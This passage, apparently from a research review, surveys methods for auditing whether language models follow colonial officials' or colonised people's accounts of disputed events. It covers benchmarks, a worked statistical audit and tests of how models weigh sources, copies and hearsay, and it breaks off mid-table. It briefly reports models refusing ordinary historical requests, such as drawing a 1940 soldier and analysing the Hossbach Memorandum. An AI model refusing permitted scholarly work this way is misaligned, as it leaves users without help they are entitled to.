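A proper experiment would vary only the share of accounts from colonised people. A researcher would start with a few hundred disputes for which accounts from both sides survive, then build four versions of the same collection, with 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the text about those disputes coming from the colonised side. The versions should otherwise be as similar as possible in total words, dates, genres and scan quality. They should also contain the same number of separate accounts, counting a petition reprinted ten times as one.

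The researcher would then train a small model on each version and test it on disputes that were in none of them. Small models are bad at answering questions, so the test should use probabilities instead. One continuation might be that the chiefs closed the river without cause, and the other that they closed it because traders had stopped paying. Luo and colleagues and Kocur both measure how unexpected a piece of text is to a model in bits per byte, where a lower number means that the model finds the text more likely. The score for each dispute would be:

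skew = bits per byte for the colonised side's version − bits per byte for the official version

A positive score means the model assigns the official version a higher probability. Both versions should be in the same plain style, or the test will measure a preference for official prose. If the average score falls steadily as the share rises from 0% to 50%, the accounts are affecting the model.

The result would be much more convincing if the experiment included a version of the collection in which unrelated text replaces the same number of official accounts, because a model might change simply from training on less of the consul's text. It would also help to train every version several times from different random starting points. Kocur trained each model only once and says he therefore can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

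Training the models would be affordable. Kocur spent about $24 on training his middle-sized model and $67 on the largest. Five runs of each of the four versions would cost about $480 for the middle-sized model and $1,340 for the largest, plus a little more for the unrelated-text version. Finding, transcribing and matching the accounts would take far longer than the training, and for many disputes the colonised side's account doesn't survive.

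A lower score would not necessarily mean a better model, because the official version is sometimes right and a model that favoured the chiefs' accounts in every dispute would also be skewed. The researcher should therefore include disputes in which independent evidence settles the facts, some in favour of each side, and check that the model moves towards the better-supported version.

The last stage would be to add modern histories to every version, post-train the models in the same way and repeat the test. If the difference between 0% and 50% remained, developers would have a strong reason to pay for transcribing petitions and mission letters. If it disappeared, they might still want those documents so that a model could report their contents, but they would have to use later training, prompts and retrieval to correct the skew.

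## Measuring whose account a model's answers follow

The obvious way to find out whose account a model follows is to ask it about disputed events and read the answers. Researchers have tried several versions of this, mostly on subjects other than colonial rule. The method matters because a model that looks fair when it has to pick between two accounts may still leave one out when it writes freely.

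### Comparing an answer with two versions of an event

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a test built from 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. Each event has two short summaries, one that follows mainstream scholarship and one that follows a distorted version promoted by a government or political movement. In 1957, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials either kept quiet or called it a small industrial accident.

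The researchers then prepared eleven prompts about each event, from a plain question to a request for a museum label or textbook chapter. Three other models compared each answer with both summaries and voted on whether it was closer to the scholarly one.

When five mid-sized models received neutral requests, the share of answers that failed ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Failed answers rarely stated the distorted version as the truth (at most 4.2% of any model's failures). They much more often softened or left out the worst facts, as 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures did. Grok-3-mini treated both versions as equally valid in 44.7% of its failures.

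Results also depended on the kind of request. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the most failures, while fact checks, data records and textbook chapters had the fewest. A museum that wants a model to write its labels should therefore test it on labels.

When the requests asked for the distorted version, failure rates rose to between 81% and 97%. Ortu and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability. But these rates are a poor measure of how much a model favors one side's account, since a model can write a nationalist speech on request and still answer a neutral question fairly.

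The test also has very little on colonial rule. Of its 500 events, only 12 happened before 1900, and half concern China, Germany, and Russia or the Soviet Union. Models failed much more often on the 50 events from Guinea (38%) than on the 75 from Germany (11%), possibly because Guinea has less documentation in English. Many colonial disputes are also less documented in English. But the Guinean example in the paper comes from Sékou Touré's government after independence, so it isn't evidence about French officials.

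A failed answer may not follow anyone's account. One model, asked to write a museum label about the 1957 accident, described a dam burst that swept away villages, which doesn't match the Soviet account or any other. The failure rate therefore includes both errors from ignorance and errors from favoring one account.

The judges also had instructions to penalise an answer for understating deaths but not for overstating them. That rule is sensible when the distorted version is Holocaust denial, but it would be a bad one for the shooting at Risdon Cove, because a model could state the highest estimate of the death toll as fact and still pass.

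### Making a model choose between two accounts

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models which of two countries' accounts of a historical event was correct. They used 109 events, such as the First Opium War, from conflicts among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. Each question gave a neutral description of the event and the two national viewpoints. A model could choose either viewpoint, call both incorrect or call both equally correct.

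On the 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time, and GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose it 71% of the time. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick most often answered that both viewpoints were equally correct. A model's country of origin was therefore a poor predictor of which viewpoint it chose.

The American viewpoint may have had better evidence in some of the 14 cases, so an 81% preference for it doesn't necessarily show skew. The study didn't establish which viewpoint the models should have preferred. Language models drafted some of the viewpoints, which the researchers then reviewed, so a model may sometimes have preferred a viewpoint because it was better written.

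The researchers also tested whether country names affected the models' answers. The first version of the test did not label the viewpoints by country. When the researchers added the correct labels, GigaChat-Max's preference for the American viewpoint fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly called the two viewpoints equally correct. When they swapped the labels, so that the American viewpoint appeared under China's name, Llama-4-Maverick called both viewpoints incorrect 76% of the time, up from 5%.

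When the country names are swapped, each viewpoint has the wrong name on it, so "both incorrect" is a reasonable answer. Salnikov and colleagues suggest instead that the swap may have confused the models. A cleaner test would remove all names and national clues from the text, then compare the models' answers with and without correct labels.

Instructions could easily override these preferences. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese viewpoint at least 93% of the time, but simply asking them to be unbiased changed little. An audit of a museum's chatbot should therefore use the museum's own instructions, because the model may behave differently without them.

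Colonised peoples hardly appear in this study. The researchers note that the dataset covers the Korean War without a Korean viewpoint. An auditor adapting the design would need accounts from people who had no state to publish them. It would also help to write both accounts in the same plain style and vary which one comes first.

### Asking in several languages

A model may follow different accounts in different languages. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* tested 13 models on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The researchers consulted a medieval historian on the wording. Each model answered yes or no, then gave a score from 1 to 10, then wrote an essay of up to 500 words, which another model scored.

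In all four languages, the models' answers largely agreed that the Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust in Romania. The answers differed by language on statements closer to national pride. Each language was scored on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the majority answer across all models and languages. Answers in Hungarian scored 0.38 on the statement that Transylvania had been predominantly Romanian in 1918, and answers in Russian scored 0.15 on a statement praising the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early record on welfare.

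The paper attributes these gaps to the national narratives in each language's training text. That is likely, but a model may also be worse at some languages. An audit of a model's answers about colonial history in English and Yoruba should include some uncontroversial questions, such as when a railway opened. If the Yoruba answers are worse on those too, a difference on the disputed events may have little to do with whose account the model follows.

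The yes-or-no questions also caused problems. The instructions forbade models to answer "It depends". One statement was that the Treaty of Trianon, which took two-thirds of Hungary's territory after the First World War, was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population. A careful historian would refuse to give a one-word answer to that. Models often agreed with a statement and then gave it a low score, or disagreed and then gave it a high one. The paper treats these reversals as a sign that the models have no stable view. Some probably are, but requiring a yes-or-no answer to a half-true statement will also produce reversals.

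Repeating the question was worthwhile because a single answer would have been misleading fairly often. In English and Hungarian, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer all four times in 75% of cases. The figure for Russian was 81%, but with 182 cases per language, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Having people mark the answers

People can notice things that a fixed set of options leaves out. In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models 1,066 questions about cultural heritage. GPT-4o labelled the answers first and was confident about roughly 30% of them. Heritage professionals checked a sample of that 30% and labelled the other 70% themselves. A second group repeated the work, and everyone discussed the disagreements.

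One question was why a museum in the United States has Benin Bronzes. The model emphasised that the museum had "purchased" them and played down the looting by British forces in 1897. "Purchased" may well be accurate for how the museum got them, but it covers only what happened after the looting. Bu and colleagues classed the answer as "historical bias", their term for emphasising some parts of an event and playing down or omitting others.

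The paper's main result is that more than 65% of the answers had some kind of fault. This figure doesn't measure historical bias alone, since it covers eight types of fault, including wrong dates and failing to mention that scholars disagree. The most common fault was an answer too general for the question. Historical bias was rarer and depended on the subject. Four of the five models showed it in 15% to 22% of their answers about buildings, artworks and other physical heritage, but no model showed it in more than 3% of its answers about folklore and customs.

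Two design choices probably affected the study's results. The researchers limited answers to 70 words, which makes it hard to fit in a second account. They also appear to have used versions of the models that hadn't been through post-training, judging by the paper's links. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot would answer.

Another of the eight faults was "selective narration". The example is an answer that described the removal of a Confederate statue favorably without mentioning people who saw the statue as part of Southern heritage. That answer left out an opinion about what to do with a statue, whereas the Benin answer left out an event. An audit of answers about colonial history should count these two kinds of omission separately, because a model can fix the second by adding a fact.

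### Looking for what an answer leaves out

Every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said, so a reader who expects a gap will always find one. A test for omissions therefore needs a list, written in advance, of what a good answer should include.

Waddington chose forest management for her test because it is uncontroversial and mainstream environmental research covers Indigenous practice extensively. When she asked the four models why they had left out Indigenous practice, each replied with an apology and the missing material, but didn't answer her question. When she asked again, one replied that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework".

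Her follow-up question helps the test distinguish accounts that a model leaves out from accounts it doesn't have. An auditor should still check anything the model adds in reply against a source, since a model asked for an Indigenous viewpoint might invent one.

The model's explanation is much weaker evidence. In April 2026 ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 for Waddington but drew one from 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Its stated reason was that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. The remark about a Western framework may be just as unreliable, even though it sounds more sensible.

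Waddington also found that models gave contradictory answers in different conversations. ChatGPT correctly directed her to a mention of an antisemitic children's book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another test, a platform answered that it could not analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg trial exhibit that undergraduates have studied for decades. An audit has to count such refusals separately, because a model that refused every question about colonial violence would be useless even though it never adopted anybody's account.

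McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, also looked for what the models' answers left out. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot a total of 112 requests, 16 of which were about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?" They conclude that the answers failed to consider explanations from the Global South. They call the study exploratory, and 16 answers are very few. They also had no list of thinkers or explanations to look for, so another reader might have judged the same answers differently.

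The other 96 requests were for stories about people with different South African names. For "Nompilo Tshuma", a model wrote about a poor neighbourhood and a family's sacrifices, while the story for "Schalk", an Afrikaner name, included a bursary and an engineering society. These requests test for stereotypes rather than the use of historical accounts, but they are better designed than the development questions because only the name and pronouns change.

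### Captions for photographs of human zoos

The largest test on colonial material covers image captioning, so it doesn't show how a language model answers questions about history. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) used 100 archival photographs of human zoos, exhibitions in Europe and the United States that put colonised people on display. In July 2024 they ran the photographs through Midjourney v6, an image generator that can also write captions, and collected 3,839 captions.

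The researchers counted how often five themes appeared in 2,000 of the captions, 20 for each photograph. A caption could have more than one theme. They searched the remaining captions for further examples.

| Theme | What it includes | Share of the 2,000 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Naming the wrong culture, or presenting the exhibition as a happy event | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Broad stereotypes, such as "tribal" | 41.6% |
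| Othering | Describing people as exotic, primitive or violent | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Describing adults as children, or as playful and willing | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals or objects | 11.1% |

Some captions are close to the organisers' own account. One photograph, from the 1958 world's fair in Brussels, shows a Belgian crowd feeding a Congolese girl across a fence, and a caption presented this as inclusivity. Another shows Congolese people whom a game hunter had kidnapped and taken to London in 1905. Captions described the adults as children and the hunter as a "caretaker".

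Other captions were simply bad. One described somebody as a "zucchini warrior", and another identified the director of the Berlin zoo as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. The study had no comparison photographs of, say, European circus performers from the same decades, so it can't separate colonial stereotypes from poor captioning in general. Comparison photographs would be especially useful for measuring cultural erasure, which includes getting somebody's culture or clothing wrong.

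The percentages also depend on the choice of photographs. Alenichev and colleagues picked ones that were already common online, so that Midjourney would probably have trained on them. Midjourney's filters rejected another 34. One researcher did the coding, using a scheme the whole group had discussed, and the group acknowledges that telling the themes apart was partly subjective. Still, the caption "African savages", which came from a modern commercial product, is hard to read as anything but an old exhibitor's vocabulary.

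### Offensive wording needs a separate score

One quick way to try to measure colonial bias is to have software search for colonial words. In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink tested how well GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B could detect such words in 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941. The models had to decide whether a highlighted word in each excerpt was contentious in that context by today's standards. Experts and paid members of the public had already judged the same words.

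The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The experts scored 0.58 among themselves, and the members of the public scored 0.51. With the best instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.53 against the human annotators and Llama scored 0.50. On the 1,254 excerpts where everybody had agreed, both models matched the experts 99% of the time.

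When the models were wrong, they usually flagged too much. GPT-4o marked 44 of the 88 words as contentious more often than people did, and only 11 less often. Both models tended to flag words regardless of how they were used. They often flagged *koppensneller* ("headhunter") where it was the name of a type of knife, and *primitief* where it described the condition of a plantation.

These models would be useful for a first pass through an archive, with a person checking the results. But even a perfect detector of offensive words couldn't measure whose account a text follows, as these invented sentences show:

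| Sentence | Offensive wording? | One-sided? |
|---|---|---|
| "The chiefs closed the river without cause." | No | Yes |
| "The consul called the chiefs 'savages' and said they had no cause; the chiefs said the traders owed them duties." | Yes, in a quotation | No |
| "The savage chiefs closed the river without cause." | Yes | Yes |
| "The consul said the chiefs had no cause; the chiefs said the traders owed them duties." | No | No |

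Training a model to avoid offensive words would lead it to write the first sentence instead of the third. The answer would be more polite, but it would still present the consul's account as fact. The same training might also discourage the second sentence, which gives the reader important information about the consul.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor picks 40 disputed events from colonial history and asks a model about each one in five separate conversations. A coder marks every answer that shows unattributed adoption, such as one that calls the British journey to Benin in January 1897 "a peaceful mission." The coder marks 130 of the 200 answers, or 65%.

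The usual margin of error for a share *p* of *n* answers is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 200, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This is too small, because the formula assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If a model has learned the consul's version of the river closure, it will probably repeat it all five times it is asked, so the fifth answer adds very little information.

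To correct for this, the auditor needs to know how similar the answers about each event are. Suppose all five answers showed unattributed adoption for 20 events, three of the five did for 6 events, two did for another 6, and none did for the remaining 8.

Five answers make ten pairs, so there are 400 pairs across the 40 events. In 72 of those pairs, or 18%, one answer showed unattributed adoption and the other didn't. If the answers were unrelated, that would happen in 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 45.5%, of pairs. The within-event correlation is then roughly:

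1 − 18 ÷ 45.5 = 0.6

With *m* answers per event and a correlation of *r*, the effective sample is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) = 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 59

The 200 answers give about as much information as 59 unrelated ones. Putting 59 into the first formula gives a margin of about 12 points instead of 7, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 77%.

Asking the same questions more often would hardly help. With 50 answers per event, the auditor would have 2,000 answers to read, and the margin would still be more than 11 points. Asking about 200 different events once each would reduce it to 7. Two or three answers per event are enough to show how much the model's answers vary, and the auditor should use the rest of the budget to find more events.

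Unattributed adoption is also a bad score to use alone. A model could get it down to zero by starting every sentence with "according to". The audit therefore needs other scores, each with its own set of answers:

| Score | An answer fails if it... | Answers counted | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed adoption | States one party's disputed claim as fact | All 200 | 130 (65%) |
| Omission | Leaves out a surviving account that was on the auditor's list | 150, on the 30 events where such an account exists | 90 (60%) |
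| Unmentioned silence | Doesn't say that the other side's account is missing | 50, on the other 10 events | 45 (90%) |
| Wrong attribution | Credits a claim to somebody who didn't make it | The 60 that name a source | 9 (15%) |
| Needless attribution | Treats a settled fact as somebody's claim | 100 extra answers, on 20 settled facts | 12 (12%) |

In "According to British officials, British troops took Benin City in 1897", the attribution is accurate but needless, because it makes an undisputed fact look doubtful. The auditor should report all five scores rather than their average, which would not show whether a model had improved its first score by getting much worse on the last. Each score also needs the correction for repeated answers.

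The auditor can tell which party a model favours only from events where independent evidence settles the dispute, because none of the five scores shows it. Suppose this evidence supports the officials in 10 of the 40 events and the colonised side in another 10. Suppose also that the model takes the wrong side in 4 of 50 answers (8%) when the officials were right, and in 19 of 50 (38%) when the colonised side was right. The 30-point gap measures perspectival skew, because a model that was merely ignorant would make both mistakes about equally often.

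With a within-event correlation of 0.6 again, the margin on that gap is about 28 points. The auditor could say from only twenty events that the model leans towards officials, but not whether it leans slightly or heavily.

### Who writes the answer key

An audit can only be as accurate as the reference answers it uses. An auditor who took the facts about the Black Hole of Calcutta from an old textbook would mark a model correct for repeating Holwell's figure of 146 prisoners. HistoricalMisinfo could have a milder form of this problem, since no professional historians took part and most of its sources are English-language or Western academic works. Salnikov and colleagues took their events mainly from Wikipedia.

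Checking answers against Wikipedia also leaves many claims undecided. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, including some on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, and then checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia. Of the claims checked from GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2%, and had too little information to settle the other 30.5%.

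An auditor who dropped the undecided claims would report that about 98% of the rest were right. Dropping them would be a serious mistake in colonial history, where a claim from a chief's petition is more likely to be missing from Wikipedia than one from a consul's dispatch. It is better to report undecided claims separately and look for evidence in archives and local histories. Saeed and Razniewski also looked beyond Wikipedia, adding 133 other websites, including those of academic publishers and governments. About 43% of the subjects the models wrote about had no Wikipedia article.

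### Who marks the answers

Coders bring their own views to the texts they label. Celli and Spathulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, compared people and language models as annotators of short historical texts and found some cultural bias in both. People tended to disagree because of personal biases. The models agreed with each other more, and when they disagreed, it was because one had skipped or invented something.

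Coders who all went to school in Britain may see "punitive expedition" as a neutral name for Britain's 1897 attack on Benin City. The auditor should include coders who know the colonised side's history and publish each group's results before combining them. If one group finds unattributed adoption in 65% of answers and the other in 45%, reporting only the 55% average would hide the disagreement between them.

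Model judges are cheaper than human ones, but they may share the bias of the model they are judging. *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' and experts' ratings of how much historical oppression different groups have suffered. The models' ratings were closer to the experts' for Brazil, Canada, the United States and Australia than for Madagascar and Algeria. The models also tended to overestimate oppression. Model judges may therefore be least reliable for countries such as Madagascar and Algeria, where auditors most need help.

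Using several judges doesn't fully solve this. In HistoricalMisinfo, one judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral requests, and another failed 28%. All three judges ranked Grok-3-mini best and Mistral-7B worst on these requests. But when the requests asked for the distorted version, the judge Gemma-3 failed Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini more often than any other model, while the other two judges failed them least. If two judges were trained on much the same text, their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

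The researchers checked the judges against five people, and the majority votes matched 86% of the time. The check covered only 30 answers, so the real error rate could be twice the 14% this suggests. People should read all 200 answers in the worked audit. A much larger audit could use a model judge after people have marked a few hundred answers, with enough from each region to show where the judge makes mistakes.

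### How quickly the results go out of date

Most of the models in these studies are old. Bu and colleagues used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which were small even then. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and the human-zoo captions are from July 2024. HistoricalMisinfo is from 2026, but the models it tests include GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini. It would be wrong to apply any of these failure rates to the leading models at the end of 2026.

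The newer models may be much better, or they could have replaced one fault with another, such as attributing everything. Waddington repeated her forestry question in March 2026 and found no improvement, but she asked only that one question of one newer model.

The designs remain useful after the results are out of date, because an auditor who keeps the 40 events, the list of expected accounts and the coding rules can run the same test on each new model and compare the answers event by event. This is more precise than comparing overall percentages, because some events are harder than others for every model. The auditor should also keep some events private, since questions and marked answers that go online can end up in the next model's training text.

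## Testing how models weigh a named source

An audit can show that a model follows officials' accounts too often, but not why. The model might give a claim extra weight because an official made it, because many documents repeat it, or because those documents state it as plain fact. Researchers have tested these explanations separately by keeping a claim the same and changing only who makes it, how often it appears, or how it is worded.

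None of these experiments used colonial records. Most used invented people and places so that models couldn't answer from memory. The results are therefore decent evidence of a model's general habits, but much weaker evidence of how it would weigh a consul's account against a chief's.

### Institutions against individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two versions. It did this once with no sources named and once with an invented source above each table. The source could be a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because models often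 favour an answer for its position. Their measure was:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% probability when neither table has a source. If that rises to 65% when a government agency backs A and a private person backs B, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

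Asking a model which sources are credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer was the opposite of the model's earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An auditor checking whether a model favours consuls over chiefs should therefore examine how it treats their claims.

A model that has learned to trust governments in general may not distinguish between a civil registry's record of somebody's date of birth, which it is sensible to trust, and a consul's opinion of why the chiefs closed a river. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than institutions on some subjects. Their four types of source also leave out the ones that matter most for colonial-era records. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model treats a Gitxsan house, which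 has its own rules for who may recite its history, as an institution or as a private person.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the attribution. If a textbook wrongly credits a trader's rumour to the consul, a model could therefore weigh the rumour as if it were an official's account.

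### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then made the less trusted claim appear twice. When two social media users each had a table with the same claim, all 13 models chose it over the government agency's version, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was almost as large, at 30 points, when one user's table appeared twice. But when both users' names stood above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still chose the agency's version. The shift came mostly from the repeated text, and hardly at all from the number of people behind it.

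Telling models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer a prompt with a repeated table as it had originally answered the prompt without the repetition. They also gave it a prompt about credibility. In the most successful comparison, between a government source and a claim with no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

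That is a good result for one small model, but the method is designed to preserve the model's original preference for official sources. A developer who used it for colonial history would reduce the extra weight the model gives to reprinted accounts but keep much of the extra weight it gives to accounts by consuls.

In most colonial disputes, both tendencies would help the official account. The consul is an official, and a government reprint, several newspapers and a textbook repeat his claim. The chiefs' petition may survive in one copy, and a model may treat its signatories as private people. The combined effect is an inference, because the experiment repeated the claim that opposed the government source. Repetition could also help modern critics of empire.

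In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) looked more closely at copies. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
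| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that used the note correctly should count three reprints as one report. The note had little effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including the true ones the researchers had mixed in. A model that did this with colonial newspapers would conclude that the consul's account was false just because editors had copied it.

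Much of that overreaction probably came from having to answer true or false. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the claims after a single report and for all of them after three reprints with the note. Tests like this should let a model express doubt.

Removing copies before the model reads them also helps. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But copies can be hard to find. Software that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions rewritten by a language model. A test that looked for new names and figures caught 91% of one model's rewrites,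 but only 17% of ordinary news articles that shared a source. Colonial histories that retell a dispatch are closer to those ordinary articles, so somebody would still have to group many of them by hand.

Newer models can be much better at noticing when reports share a source if the prompt states where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared two messengers who passed on the same record with two who each passed on a separate record. The difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. But in another arrangement of the evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point, so one good result doesn't show that a model will always notice copies. Colonial newspapers also rarely identify their sources as clearly as these prompts did.

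### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

A reader should move further towards a claim when a reliable source makes it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, in nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models. Each trial had three steps:

1. The researchers asked a question with a numerical answer, such as Haiti's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984.
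2. They told the model that a named news website had given a particular answer. This was the true figure, or the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, two or three.
3. They asked what the model thought now, and recorded how far its answer had moved.

They used 132 real news websites, with reliability scores that combined several existing ratings. The main measure was:

source discernment = ρ(|*P*₁ − *P*₂|, *S*)

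*P*₁ is the model's first answer, *P*₂ is its second, and *S* is the website's reliability score. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model always moves its answer further for a more reliable website and 0 if there is no such pattern. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06.

Those scores are poor partly because the formula compares raw changes across questions. A small change to a country's population is a far bigger number than a huge change to a percentage, and this would hide some of the effect of the source. A second measure avoids the problem by comparing trials with the same question and the same size of error. It gives the chance that the model moved further for the more reliable of two websites. Every model scored 0.51 or 0.52, and guessing would give 0.50, so the website's reliability still made almost no difference.

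How far the models moved correlated only weakly with a source's popularity (0.07) and even less with its reliability (0.03). The difference would worry anyone comparing *The Times* of London with a small Lagos newspaper if the effects were larger, but popularity explains only about half a percent of the variation.

The models made the best use of outside information on the question sets where their first answers were already the most accurate. Those first answers were also much more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. This is discouraging for colonial history, because if the same is true of historical questions, a good document may help a model least on the subjects where its own answers are least accurate.

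Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four longer prompts:

- **Rate the source first.** The model scored the website's reliability from 0 to 1, then updated its answer accordingly. Source discernment rose to 0.089, from an average of about 0.04.
- **Update like a Bayesian.** This also improved source discernment, but the models moved too far in general and more often gave up correct answers.
- **Check the first answer.** The models became more likely to keep an answer that was already right.
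- **Think step by step.** This improved two measures of whether models moved more for claims that were closer to the truth.

The rating prompt more than doubled the score but still left it very low. The models' own ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had only a moderate idea of which websites were reliable. How far they moved had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.089 with the published ones, so the prompt mostly made them act on their own opinions of the sources. Nobody has published reliability scores for consuls and fishermen. A model asked to rate them would have to rely on what it had picked up from its training text, and might then favour the consul more than before. A developer should test this prompt on colonial material before using it.

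The oldest of these 13 models date from before 2024, and the newest is GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues tested later models and included the sources' track records in the prompt. Two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records. A source that is right half the time doesn't help a model choose between two possibilities, so the model should side with the source that has the better track record and change its answer after the swap.

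GPT-6 Sol always did. The swap changed Kimi-K2.6's choices by 88 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. It made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B, even though that model identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time. A model can therefore identify the more reliable source without using that information in its choices. A written rule about how to weigh evidence helped two other Qwen models, increasing the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points.

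If historians have checked a colonial consul's earlier reports against other sources, a developer could give the model the results. To use invented figures, the consul might have been right about shipping in nine reports out of ten and about the chiefs' motives in two out of six. Compiling real figures would be slow, but separate figures for each subject would be better than a single score, because the same official can be reliable on one subject and very unreliable on another.

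### Hearsay and plain statements

Models also respond to how a claim is worded. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, then asked again after adding new information. In the paper's example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain until you learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

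In all 15 set-ups, covering models from several companies, the plain version moved the average probability in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points. The hearsay version moved it less in 14 set-ups, and the difference was statistically clear in 13, where it ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, hearsay reduced the average movement from 25.3 points to 19.9 and slightly increased the share of cases in which the probability moved in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7%.

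Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, though the study cannot show how large it should be. Books on colonial history often apply the discount to only one side. An invented example is "The chiefs closed the river without cause, though they claimed that traders owed them duties." Both halves are somebody's account, but only the chiefs' half looks like hearsay. If Jhang's result carries over, that half would lose a few points because of the author's wording.

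Naming a source made a claim stronger in Schuster and colleagues' test, while reporting a claim made it weaker in Jhang's, but the two tests used different comparisons. Schuster and colleagues compared a named source with a table marked as having no source, whereas Jhang compared a reported claim with something the model had supposedly learned for itself. Jhang's speaker was also anonymous. "The consul said that" might weaken a claim less than "someone said that", but only a test with named speakers can settle this.

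### Witnesses who credit a spirit

Many accounts by colonised people explain events through gods or spirits, as do many missionaries' letters. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes a related experiment set in an invented village where two men forecast the river's level every week. The model read a 20-week log in which one man had been right 18 times and the other 10.

One of the men then explained a local event, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely the explanation was. There were eight events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. A summer fever, for example, might have started in the goat pens, or the spirits of the burial ground might have sent it. The score was:

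trust gap = rating when the better forecaster gives the explanation − rating when the weaker forecaster gives it

In some prompts, the better forecaster also said how he made his forecasts, either from a marked post in the water or from what the river spirit showed him.

| Model | Natural explanation | Spiritual explanation | Natural explanation, forecaster reads a post | Natural explanation, forecaster credits a spirit |
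|---|---|---|---|---|
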